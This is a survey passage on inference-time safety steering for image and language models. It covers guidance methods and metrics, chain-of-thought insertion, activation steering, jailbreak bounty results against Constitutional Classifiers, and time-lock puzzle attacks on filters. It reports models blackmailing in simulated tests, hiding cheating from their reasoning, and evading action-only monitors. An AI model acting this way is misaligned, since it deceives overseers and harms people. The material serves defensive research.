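As with the robot arm that stacked blocks, guidance has the most influence in the early steps, which largely settle what the picture will contain. By default, Safety-Guided Flow acts only in the first 20% of the run, or about 10 steps out of 50. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) notes that with this default the method never acts in a four-step generator, so its tests on such a generator had to apply the method throughout the run.

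Early guidance can also change the whole picture, including its harmless parts. Safe Latent Diffusion therefore waits before it starts guiding, for 7 steps at its strong setting, 10 at medium and 15 at weak. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some unsafe images become almost fixed within the first five steps, apparently because the generator had memorised them from its training data. Guidance that starts later can't change them much.

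Masks allow early steering without altering the whole image. Detect-and-Guide finds unsafe regions from the network's attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word. Before tuning, the map for "nude person" spread into the background and marked a cat. Li, Zhang and colleagues corrected this by tuning the embedding on five unsafe images and three safe ones. The method then guides only the marked regions.

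In images generated from 931 prompts collected from real users, NudeNet detected 1,070 exposed body parts without guidance, 207 with the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and 86 with Detect-and-Guide. Detect-and-Guide also changed the images from harmless prompts less, with an FID of 24 relative to the unguided images, compared with 41 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

SP-Guard adjusts the strength of the correction as well as its location. Over the first ten sampling steps, it averages the cosine similarity between the direction toward the prompt and the direction toward the unsafe text to get a risk score. It then applies a correction proportional to that score, but only to the tenth of the latent's values that the unsafe text affects most. The correction is four times as strong at first as in the later steps.

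On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, SP-Guard reduced the share of images judged unsafe, averaged across four classifiers, from 79% to 25%. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting reduced it to 34%. That setting was slightly safer than SP-Guard on the other three prompt sets, but it did far more damage to harmless images, raising FID from 19.4 without guidance to 33.9, compared with 20.8 for SP-Guard.

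Kil and colleagues also steer each region in its own direction, using separate masks for different kinds of unsafe content. Each region is steered toward a safe counterpart, such as a clothed person instead of a naked one. The method starts steering only once a test detects that the image is beginning to move toward the unwanted content. When they removed this test and steered at every step, the share of safe and relevant images across seven categories fell from 74% to 64%.

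### What FID and CLIP score measure

FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the calculation fits a normal distribution to each collection's features. If there were only one feature, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full formula extends this to many features and the correlations between them. A low FID means the collections look alike overall. It doesn't show whether any particular image follows its prompt, because a safeguard could replace a requested picture with a different realistic one without raising FID.

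FID also depends on the number of images and the reference collection, so values from different studies are not comparable. For the same guided generator, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports an FID of 21.0 on 10,000 images and 17.1 on the full set of about 30,000.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and its prompt, often multiplied by 100. On an unsafe prompt, a lower score can mean that a safeguard worked, because the image no longer shows everything the prompt describes. Researchers usually avoid this problem by measuring FID and CLIP score on harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Kil and colleagues object that a safeguard may preserve the images generated from these captions and still ruin the ones generated from sensitive prompts.

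### Testing the methods together

Decoupled Safety Control, published in October 2026, adds to existing guidance methods. At each step, it compares a proposed correction with the direction toward the harmless content of the prompt. It can remove any overlap between the two, and it leaves the original safeguard's step unchanged if the correction looks unreliable. Its own correction weakens over the last 28% of the steps.

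The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of adversarial prompts about nudity. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet classified as unsafe, along with FID and CLIP score on harmless captions.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81% | 96% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48% | 63% | 88% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
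| with Safety-Guided Flow | 23% | 35% | 30% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 9% | 6% | 17% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 35% | 60% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5% | 16% | 42% | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 14% | 17% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

Safe Latent Diffusion was the least effective safeguard and considerably degraded harmless images. SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control had the lowest unsafe rate on two of the three sets. It also had the best FID, meaning its images were statistically the closest to real photographs, closer even than those generated with no safeguard. However, they matched their captions slightly less well than the unguided images did.

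Ring-A-Bell contained only 79 prompts, so the 2.5% figure represents two images, and the 5% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow represents four. A difference that small could be due to chance. On MMA-Diffusion, which had 1,000 prompts, the advantage over Safety-Guided Flow was far too large to be due to chance, but the best combination still produced an unsafe image for one prompt in six.

The new method's control of strength and timing accounted for much of the improvement on MMA-Diffusion. When the researchers replaced it with SAFREE's, the unsafe rate rose from 17% to 49%. None of the other four parts made as much difference.

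### Judges that disagree

The unsafe rate depends on whether people or NudeNet label the images. Five doctoral students also labelled the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 13% of the images from SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control unsafe, close to the 17% that NudeNet flagged. They judged 44% of those from Safe Latent Diffusion with Safety-Guided Flow unsafe, while NudeNet flagged 30%.

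Kil and colleagues tested many of the same methods, using a vision-language model to classify images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or not relevant, meaning that the picture no longer contained the kind of subject in question. On MMA-Diffusion, adding Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE reduced the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 32% to 13%. But the share of the same images that the vision-language model classified as fully unsafe barely changed, from 20% to 19%.

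The new judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with the majority of human labellers on 83% of 328 images when safe and partly unsafe counted as one group. But it rated 85 images fully unsafe, and people agreed on only 32 of them.

The main advantage of grading images with a vision-language model is that a ruined picture doesn't count as a success. For 60 prompts related to self-harm, Q16, an older classifier, flagged 82% of the unguided images and 13% of those made with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. But by the vision-language model's ratings, the share of images that were both relevant and at most partly unsafe fell from 43% without guidance to 5% with it. The rest were fully unsafe or had lost their subject.

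Removing several kinds of content at once can be less effective. When Kil and colleagues used SAFREE against seven categories together, its average success rate fell from 55% to 42%, largely because more images lost their subject. Their own method stayed at about 73%, but it took 14 seconds per image, compared with 8.7 for SAFREE and 2.6 for the unguided generator.

### A blocked image or an altered one

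None of these comparisons tests a checker as a safeguard. Yu and Moon ran Stable Diffusion's checker on their images, but only as one of four classifiers used to evaluate the results. The studies therefore can't show whether guidance works better than blocking and resampling on the same prompts.

Running times allow a rough comparison between guidance and resampling. In the time SAFREE takes to make one image, the unguided generator can make three. If 25% of the images from a prompt are unsafe, a perfect checker would find at least one safe image among three draws 98% of the time. If 80% are unsafe, it would do so only 49% of the time. Checking images partway through generation, as FlowGuard does, would allow more draws in the same time. Resampling is a reasonable choice for prompts that only sometimes produce unsafe images, while guidance can help more when nearly every image is unsafe.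 However, many people who send such prompts want unsafe images, so a service may prefer to refuse the prompts.

The two approaches also look different to the user. A black image makes it obvious that the checker blocked the output, so the user can complain about a false alarm or reword the request. Guidance returns an ordinary-looking picture. In Yu and Moon's examples, it put clothes on naked figures and replaced blood with harmless red objects. The user may not notice the change without seeing the unguided version.

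Steering an image without telling the user can mislead people with legitimate requests. One of the UnlearnDiff prompts asks for a painting of a female body by Artemisia Gentileschi, a 17th-century artist who painted nudes. An art student who received a clothed figure might think it was a fair imitation of her work. A service could avoid this by telling users when it has steered an image, and a risk score like SP-Guard's would help it decide when to tell them.

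## Steering language models during writing and reasoning

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so a sampler with a value function can correct the probability of every candidate without gradients or particles.

### Rejecting whole texts or single tokens

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* how much computation steering can save. Their example is a model whose only tokens are the letters a, b and c, each written with probability 1/3, under a rule that forbids c.

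A text of L letters obeys the rule with probability (2/3)ᴸ, which is 0.03% for 20 letters. Whole-output rejection, which discards each failed text and starts again, therefore takes an average of about 3,300 attempts. Stopping each attempt at its first c shortens the average attempt to three letters, but producing one valid text still takes about 10,000 letters in total.

Step-level rejection redraws single letters instead of whole texts. The sampler draws the next letter from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to the value of the resulting text. With j letters still to write, the exact value is (2/3)ʲ if the text contains no c and zero otherwise. Since a and b lead to equal values, the sampler accepts every a and b and rejects every c. This takes 1.5 draws per letter on average, or 30 for the whole text.

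Both methods make every permitted text equally likely, but whole-output rejection requires much more sampling as the text gets longer. For 400 letters, step-level rejection takes about 600 draws and whole-output rejection about 10⁷⁰ attempts.

### How small errors add up

In practice, developers train a network to estimate the value function, and the network makes mistakes.

Suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a text of 20 letters, where the average number of a's rises only from 10 to 10.5. In a text of 400 letters, the average rises from 200 to 209.5, almost a full standard deviation (10). Texts with at least 205 a's should make up 33% of the output, but they make up 69%. The bias grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows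 only with the square root of the length, so a long enough text almost always has too many a's.

None of these texts contains a c, so the rule still holds. The error affects only how closely the permitted texts match what the base model usually writes.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a second example, in which the value function is one step late. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the score favors 1s enough that exact steering would write them 73% of the time. If the value function ignores the newest digit, it gives both choices the same value, so step-level steering has no effect. The guards for streamed text that detect harm some tokens after it begins have a similar delay.

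### A sampler that can erase

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler, VGB, that sometimes erases the last token. VGB stands for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. Let y be the unfinished text, yz the same text with token z added, and ĥ the estimated value function. Each possible move has a weight:

- erase the last token: ĥ(y)
- add token z: p(z | y)·ĥ(yz)

At each step, the sampler stays where it is with probability one half, which ensures that the process converges. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. For a finished text, ĥ is the true weight exp(λr).

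In the three-letter example, the sampler still adds an a too often, but it erases more often after an a (51.2% of moves) than after a b (48.8%), which exactly cancels the excess.

To see why, let p(y) be the probability that the base model starts a text with y. Suppose the sampler visits each y in proportion to p(y) times the total weight of the moves available there. It then moves from y to yz at a rate proportional to

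p(y)·p(z | y)·ĥ(yz) = p(yz)·ĥ(yz)

The sampler moves back from yz to y at the same rate as it moves forward, because erasing has weight ĥ(yz). When the moves between every pair of neighbours balance, the distribution of visits stays the same. The only move from a finished text is to erase, with weight exp(λr), so the sampler visits finished texts in proportion to p·exp(λr). This is the tilted distribution, and errors in the intermediate values do not change it.

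The drawback is that VGB is slow. With exact values, the weights of all the additions sum to ĥ(y), because the value of a text is the average value of its continuations. Writing and erasing are then equally likely, so the length of the text follows a random walk, which takes about L² moves to cover a distance of L. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB needs roughly L² steps to approach the right distribution, times a factor that depends on the errors in ĥ. Many runs end on an unfinished text, and repeating them raises the total to about L³, although a small change to the algorithm brings it back to L². For 400 letters, L² is 160,000, which is far more than 600 draws with a perfect value function but still feasible, unlike 10⁷⁰ attempts.

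The proof requires an exact check of the finished text and intermediate estimates that are all within a fixed factor of the truth. If the estimates are accurate only on average and there is no exact check, the guarantee is only that most of the texts VGB should produce are not drastically rarer than they should be.

### Tests with brackets and code

In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of correctly nested brackets, 80% of them square. They then gave it an opening made only of round brackets, which it usually failed to complete correctly. They built a value function from 10,000 of the model's own completions. Their version of best-of-N used this function to choose among several short blocks of tokens at a time.

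| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-level rejection | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, 16 tokens at a time | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always choosing the best token was the most accurate method, but it kept producing the same few texts. With 32 candidates per token, it produced only one distinct correct text. VGB was nearly as accurate, and its texts were much more varied. The version with momentum, which makes the sampler less likely to reverse direction, took a fifth as many steps.

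With step-level rejection, the first fatal mistake often came between the fourth and eighth of the 17 positions, and the estimated value usually dropped soon afterwards. A sampler that can erase text therefore has a chance to repair the mistake long before it finishes writing.

Another test used 12 openings that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time, with an exact check at the end. Resampling whole texts took 604 steps on average, and VGB took 416. VGB matched the correct distribution of opening-bracket positions more closely than step-level rejection did, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version was no better than step-level rejection on this measure. Resampling whole texts avoids this error and needs no value function. Training a value function on 10,000 completions takes 170,000 steps, so VGB would have to produce about 900 texts from a single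 opening before it saved any computation. VGB's advantage over resampling grows as correct texts become rarer.

The third test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, to write test cases for a Python function. Compared with step-level rejection, VGB produced test cases whose list lengths were closer to the right distribution, while the types of data and the number of distinct cases were about the same. VGB also produced valid test cases more often when the value function averaged the model's activations over many tokens, but not when it used only the latest token's activations.

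### Locally constrained decoding

Programmers who need text in a strict format often use a simpler method, locally constrained decoding. At each step, it removes every token that would break the format, and the model samples from the rest. This is step-level rejection with the format rule as the value function, so every text that has not yet broken the rule has the same value.

The finished text always obeys the rule, but locally constrained decoding doesn't look ahead. In the earlier example, 90% of completions from state B and 30% from state C are acceptable. Neither state breaks the rule yet, so the method enters each half the time, whereas exact steering enters B 75% of the time.

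Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e". The base model succeeded in six of 10,000 attempts, so rejecting whole outputs would take about 1,700 attempts per story. Locally constrained decoding produced one story about someone who wanted to buy "two hamburgars". The model had probably started the word "hamburgers" and, because the usual ending was forbidden, produced the nearest permitted one.

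VGB can go back and choose another word. In this test it had no trained value function. It used αʲ for any text that obeyed the rule, where j is the number of tokens still to write and α is a constant. If a share s of the base model's probability for the next token falls on permitted tokens, the next move erases the last token with probability

α / (α + s)

With α = 0.3, the probability that VGB goes back is 25% when s = 90% and 86% when s = 5%. VGB therefore goes back mostly where the model is likely to write something forbidden.

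In pairwise comparisons, a language model rated VGB's stories as more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding for a wide range of α. A larger language model also assigned VGB's stories higher probability, and the gap grew with the length of the text. VGB generally took more computation, but locally constrained decoding can get stuck when nearly all the likely tokens are forbidden, and it took 148,251 steps to generate one 16-token story.

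A short program can check exactly whether a text contains a given letter, but judging whether advice is dangerous requires a learned scorer, even when the text is finished. VGB then reproduces that scorer's mistakes, though it still avoids most of the compounding of errors during generation.

### Writing into the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can steer the answer by putting their own words into these steps. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses a program that detects a trigger, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait", and inserts a fixed sentence. The model continues as if it had written the sentence itself. This requires no training and almost no extra computation.

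One test measured whether models ignored instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The inserted sentence, written in the first person, told the model to follow only the instructions in the task itself. The researchers compared this with a similar reminder in the prompt. The table shows the share of hidden instructions each model ignored.

| Model | No safeguard | Reminder in prompt | Inserted sentence | Both |
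|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Neither method was always better than the other, but using both worked best for every model. Adding the sentence changed the quality of the models' ordinary work by less than one percentage point. The smallest model's high score without a safeguard is probably due to its limited ability, since it may have been unable to carry out the hidden instructions.

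The safety test used XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Without a safeguard, the three R1 models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose by about 40 percentage points when the reasoning began with an inserted sentence in which the model describes itself as helpful, respectful and honest. The number of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2% for the two larger models and by more for the smallest.

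Insertion also added to the effect of safety prompts. When a prompt told R1-Qwen-32B to put safety before other goals, the model with the inserted sentence refused about 75% of harmful requests and still answered about 95% of harmless ones. This was similar to GPT-4o, which had been trained for safety. On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of harmful requests, insertion raised refusals from just under 70% with a standard safety prompt to about 87%.

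At a refusal rate of 75%, the model still answers one harmful request in four. Needless refusals may be rarer in ordinary use, because the harmless requests in XSTest are deliberately confusing. A longer, more detailed safety instruction increased both wanted and needless refusals. The researchers compared insertion only with prompts, so their results do not show whether checking the finished answer would have worked better.

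The sentence had the most effect at the start of the reasoning and less in the middle or near the end. The researchers suspect that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect once the model has followed it for a while. They also found that, while reasoning, the models attended far more to their own earlier reasoning than to the prompt, which may be why a sentence in the reasoning can work when a reminder in the prompt does not.

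### Resampling a passage

Text that developers insert later may have very little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from blackmailing people or exposing their private information in simulated scenarios. They added sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or pointed out alternatives, usually at the five points in the reasoning that most affected the outcome. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in another run.

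They compared this with resampling, which is rejection sampling applied to a single sentence. At the chosen point, the model writes a batch of candidate sentences, and the system keeps those closest in meaning to the desired sentence.

The borrowed and handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models went through with the threat. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of the inserted sentences had no visible effect even on the next few lines, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

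The inserted sentences still changed the immediate plan in 62% to 65% of cases, almost as often as the resampled ones (67%), so much of the difference in the final outcome must arise later. Macar and colleagues observed that inserted text often clashed with the surrounding reasoning, and that the models ignored it or soon overrode it. This is another form of distribution shift, because the model would rarely have written the sentence itself.

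These results seem to conflict with the large effect of a single sentence on XSTest. Position probably explains part of the difference, since the XSTest sentence came before any reasoning. Refusing a request is also simpler than abandoning a plan that the model has already worked out. Like any filter, resampling cannot supply a kind of sentence that the model never writes at that point.

### Adding a direction to the activations

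A third method changes the network's activations instead of its text. If a is the list of activations at some point in the network, the system replaces it with

a + α·d

where d is a direction associated with some behavior and α sets the strength. Developers often find d by averaging the activations in examples that show the behavior and subtracting the average from examples that don't. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) picks out behaviors such as testing an idea on examples as targets for this method.

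The effect is easiest to see at the last step of the network, which gives each token a score w·a and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding α·d to a multiplies each token's probability by exp(α·w·d) before rescaling. If this factor is e for "Wait" and 1 for every other token, a 5% chance of writing "Wait" becomes 12.5%. This resembles tilting, except that the factor doesn't depend on how the text will end. If the change is made earlier in the network, later layers transform it, which makes its effect harder to predict.

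*VERS* (2026) describes a way to choose a steering direction by editing text. One network turns a reasoning model's activations into a written explanation, the researchers edit the explanation, and another network turns both versions back into activations. The steering direction is the difference between these two sets of activations. In one test, the researchers added it once, at a break between paragraphs, and counted how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

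| Added to the activations | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit toward doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit toward continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random direction of equal length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The random direction had little effect, so the meaning of the edit mattered, not just the disturbance. But a single small edit toward continuing often failed, and the model still expressed doubt in three quarters of the cases where it had been about to do so. Making the edit stronger was not an option, because at greater strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

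Stronger steering can also damage the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers changed models' activations to push them toward the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. When this worked, the written reasoning often contained made-up claims or a conclusion that did not follow from the earlier steps. Hallucinations, a separate category in the study, made up a growing share of the cases as the steering got stronger. A reader would see an argument for the answer but no sign of the steering.

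Some side effects are benign. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026), steering an eight-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles shortened its reasoning by almost ten steps on average where its answers had been wrong, apparently by cutting unproductive loops. Reasoning that had already been correct became about two steps longer. These experiments on activations measured doubt, logic and answers, so they do not show how many harmful or harmless requests a model would refuse under such steering.

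### When the written reasoning does not carry the decision

Editing a chain of thought can change a model's behavior only if the edited words influence the decision. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing sentences from the reasoning that led to blackmail. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text, then measured how much the outcomes changed.

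Sentences in which the model put its own survival first were the easiest to eliminate, usually within four rounds, but removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A safeguard that deletes the most alarming statement may therefore not change the model's decision.

Sometimes there is no single sentence to remove. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint led the model to that answer but its chain of thought never mentioned the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences.

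The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the copied text got longer. The hint influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and models with a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Each sentence looked reasonable enough that the model didn't immediately correct it, and a safeguard that reacts to suspicious phrases would have had nothing to edit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found the same problem when it tested models for cheating. Every model in these tests tried to cheat, and AISI reports that the models often did not mention it in their chain of thought. A program that inserts a warning only when a word like "cheat" appears would miss those cases.

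Researchers had expected that visible reasoning might become less useful for oversight, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called it a promising but fragile opportunity. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still offered some reassurance, since a model that cannot control its written reasoning can't easily use it to hide anything. By November, the outlook was worse. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written steps, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

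Tests of the newest models support the same conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier models could, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when instructed to. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

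These tests concern monitoring, but the same changes could weaken steering through text. If a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, an inserted sentence may affect only part of the process behind the answer. A model with more control over its reasoning could also write as if it accepted the sentence and then act differently. Changing the activations and checking finished answers or actions don't depend on the model's written reasoning. However, AISI also found that recent models, when told to break out of weakly protected test environments, were more likely than earlier models to get past a monitor that checked only their actions.

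## Resistance to being circumvented

How well a safeguard resists circumvention depends first on who runs the model. Users of an online service can only choose what to send it, while someone with a copy of the model can also change the program around it.

### Who controls the code

Steering is no safer than filtering against someone who has a copy of the model. The program calls a steering routine during sampling or an output filter afterward, and whoever runs it can delete either call, leaving only the base model. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Saffron-1* for their own method of steering language models, which they say works only for closed models.

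Retraining leaves no separate routine to delete, but further training can undo it. Qiu and colleagues cite a case in which researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $0.20, using a training service OpenAI offered its customers.

A copy of a published model can still be protected if a company runs it on its own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the safeguards. But outsiders know the weights, and can practise attacks on their own copy for as long as they like.

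### Checking the answer together with the question

Anthropic has paid people to attack the safeguards it designs for its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to check users' messages and another to check Claude's answers. A third model wrote training examples for each rule in a "constitution", a written list of what is permitted and forbidden. At every token, the answer checker estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

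The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got six fully detailed answers, across several reports.

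Getting six answers out of ten may be of little use if a project needs every step. If each step of a ten-step project has an independent 60% chance of a full answer, someone gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues present this kind of calculation as an illustration, since real steps are not independent or equally hard.

One reported bypass seemed to succeed, but this was because a server fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Even a good classifier is therefore not enough if the surrounding program stops the output too late.

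The prototype that withstood these attacks was too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. It stopped more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone. But the paper reports only automated tests of this version; the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype.

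Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a checker can miss harm if it reads an answer without the question. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer as it is generated, together with the preceding conversation. They then reduced the computation it needs in two stages. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

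| System | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

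Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get around the last system. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as those given without safeguards.

The failure counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the first and last systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The three newer systems' combined eight failures in 993,000 queries are harder to attribute to chance, but the questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

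The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in the final system, but the new design explains only a small part of that drop. The older design, retrained and with new thresholds, already had a refusal rate of just 0.073%. The 0.38% was also a rough estimate, based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

Attacks that get past a checker can also make the model's answers less accurate. Of two attacks of the kind that worked against separate checks, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

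### Cascades and activation probes

In a cascade, a checker that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a better checker. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. Its misses matter more, since the second stage never checks the conversations it doesn't pass on.

In the first cascade, the first-stage checker used about a third as much compute as the better checker and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The total was therefore 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the better checker on everything, and the first-stage checker accounted for 77% of it. The final system replaces the first-stage checker with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute, and passes on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

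The probe is a linear classifier that reads the activations Claude computes anyway. If a is the list of activations from all the layers at one token, the probe's estimate is

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe raises the same timing problem as training a guard for streamed text. Each label applies to a whole conversation, so two conversations with the same harmless opening can have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant. Tokens that look harmless get little weight,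 so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily because its weight is large.

When the probe passes a conversation to the second classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combined score works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

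This system lies between steering and filtering. Like activation steering, it uses information from inside the generator as it produces text, but it can use that information only to stop the answer.

### What cryptography implies about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, even a better filter could not catch everything. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. Given almost any varied source of harmless prompts, they construct a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

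The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The standard example is to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times. Someone who knows the primes p and q can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

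Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33 = 3 × 11. The slow method needs ten squarings. The fast one divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t can be as large as the designer likes. The theorem assumes that no shortcut exists for people who don't know the primes, and that parallel computers don't help.

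The constructed prompts look harmless because they come from the same kind of generator as harmless prompts. The only difference is that the random choices behind their wording contain a message locked by a puzzle. The constructed model recovers these choices, takes the time needed to solve the puzzle, and follows the message. A filter that runs faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and the choices look random until it is solved.

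No ordinary chatbot works like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived. But they argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. The theorem shows that no fast prompt filter works for every possible model, though one may still work for a particular real model.

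The result also depends on the filter being much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that anyone with an equally powerful, trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to be good at judging. Sharma and colleagues' prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers built from the same model, which required considerable computation. Two further theorems remove the speed requirement but assume that the model helps the attacker, through a shared secret or a published key.

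In the main theorem, the constructed model answers the hidden message in ordinary text, so a filter on its output might still catch the harm. A separate theorem covers output filters, including ones that use more computing power than the model. For any model, it constructs another with harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. The theorem achieves this by defining harm with a separate measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that can take far longer to evaluate than either of them takes to run.

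Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns outputs whose effects are hard to foresee, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem therefore does not apply to a collision test, or to a classifier that looks for known weapon recipes.

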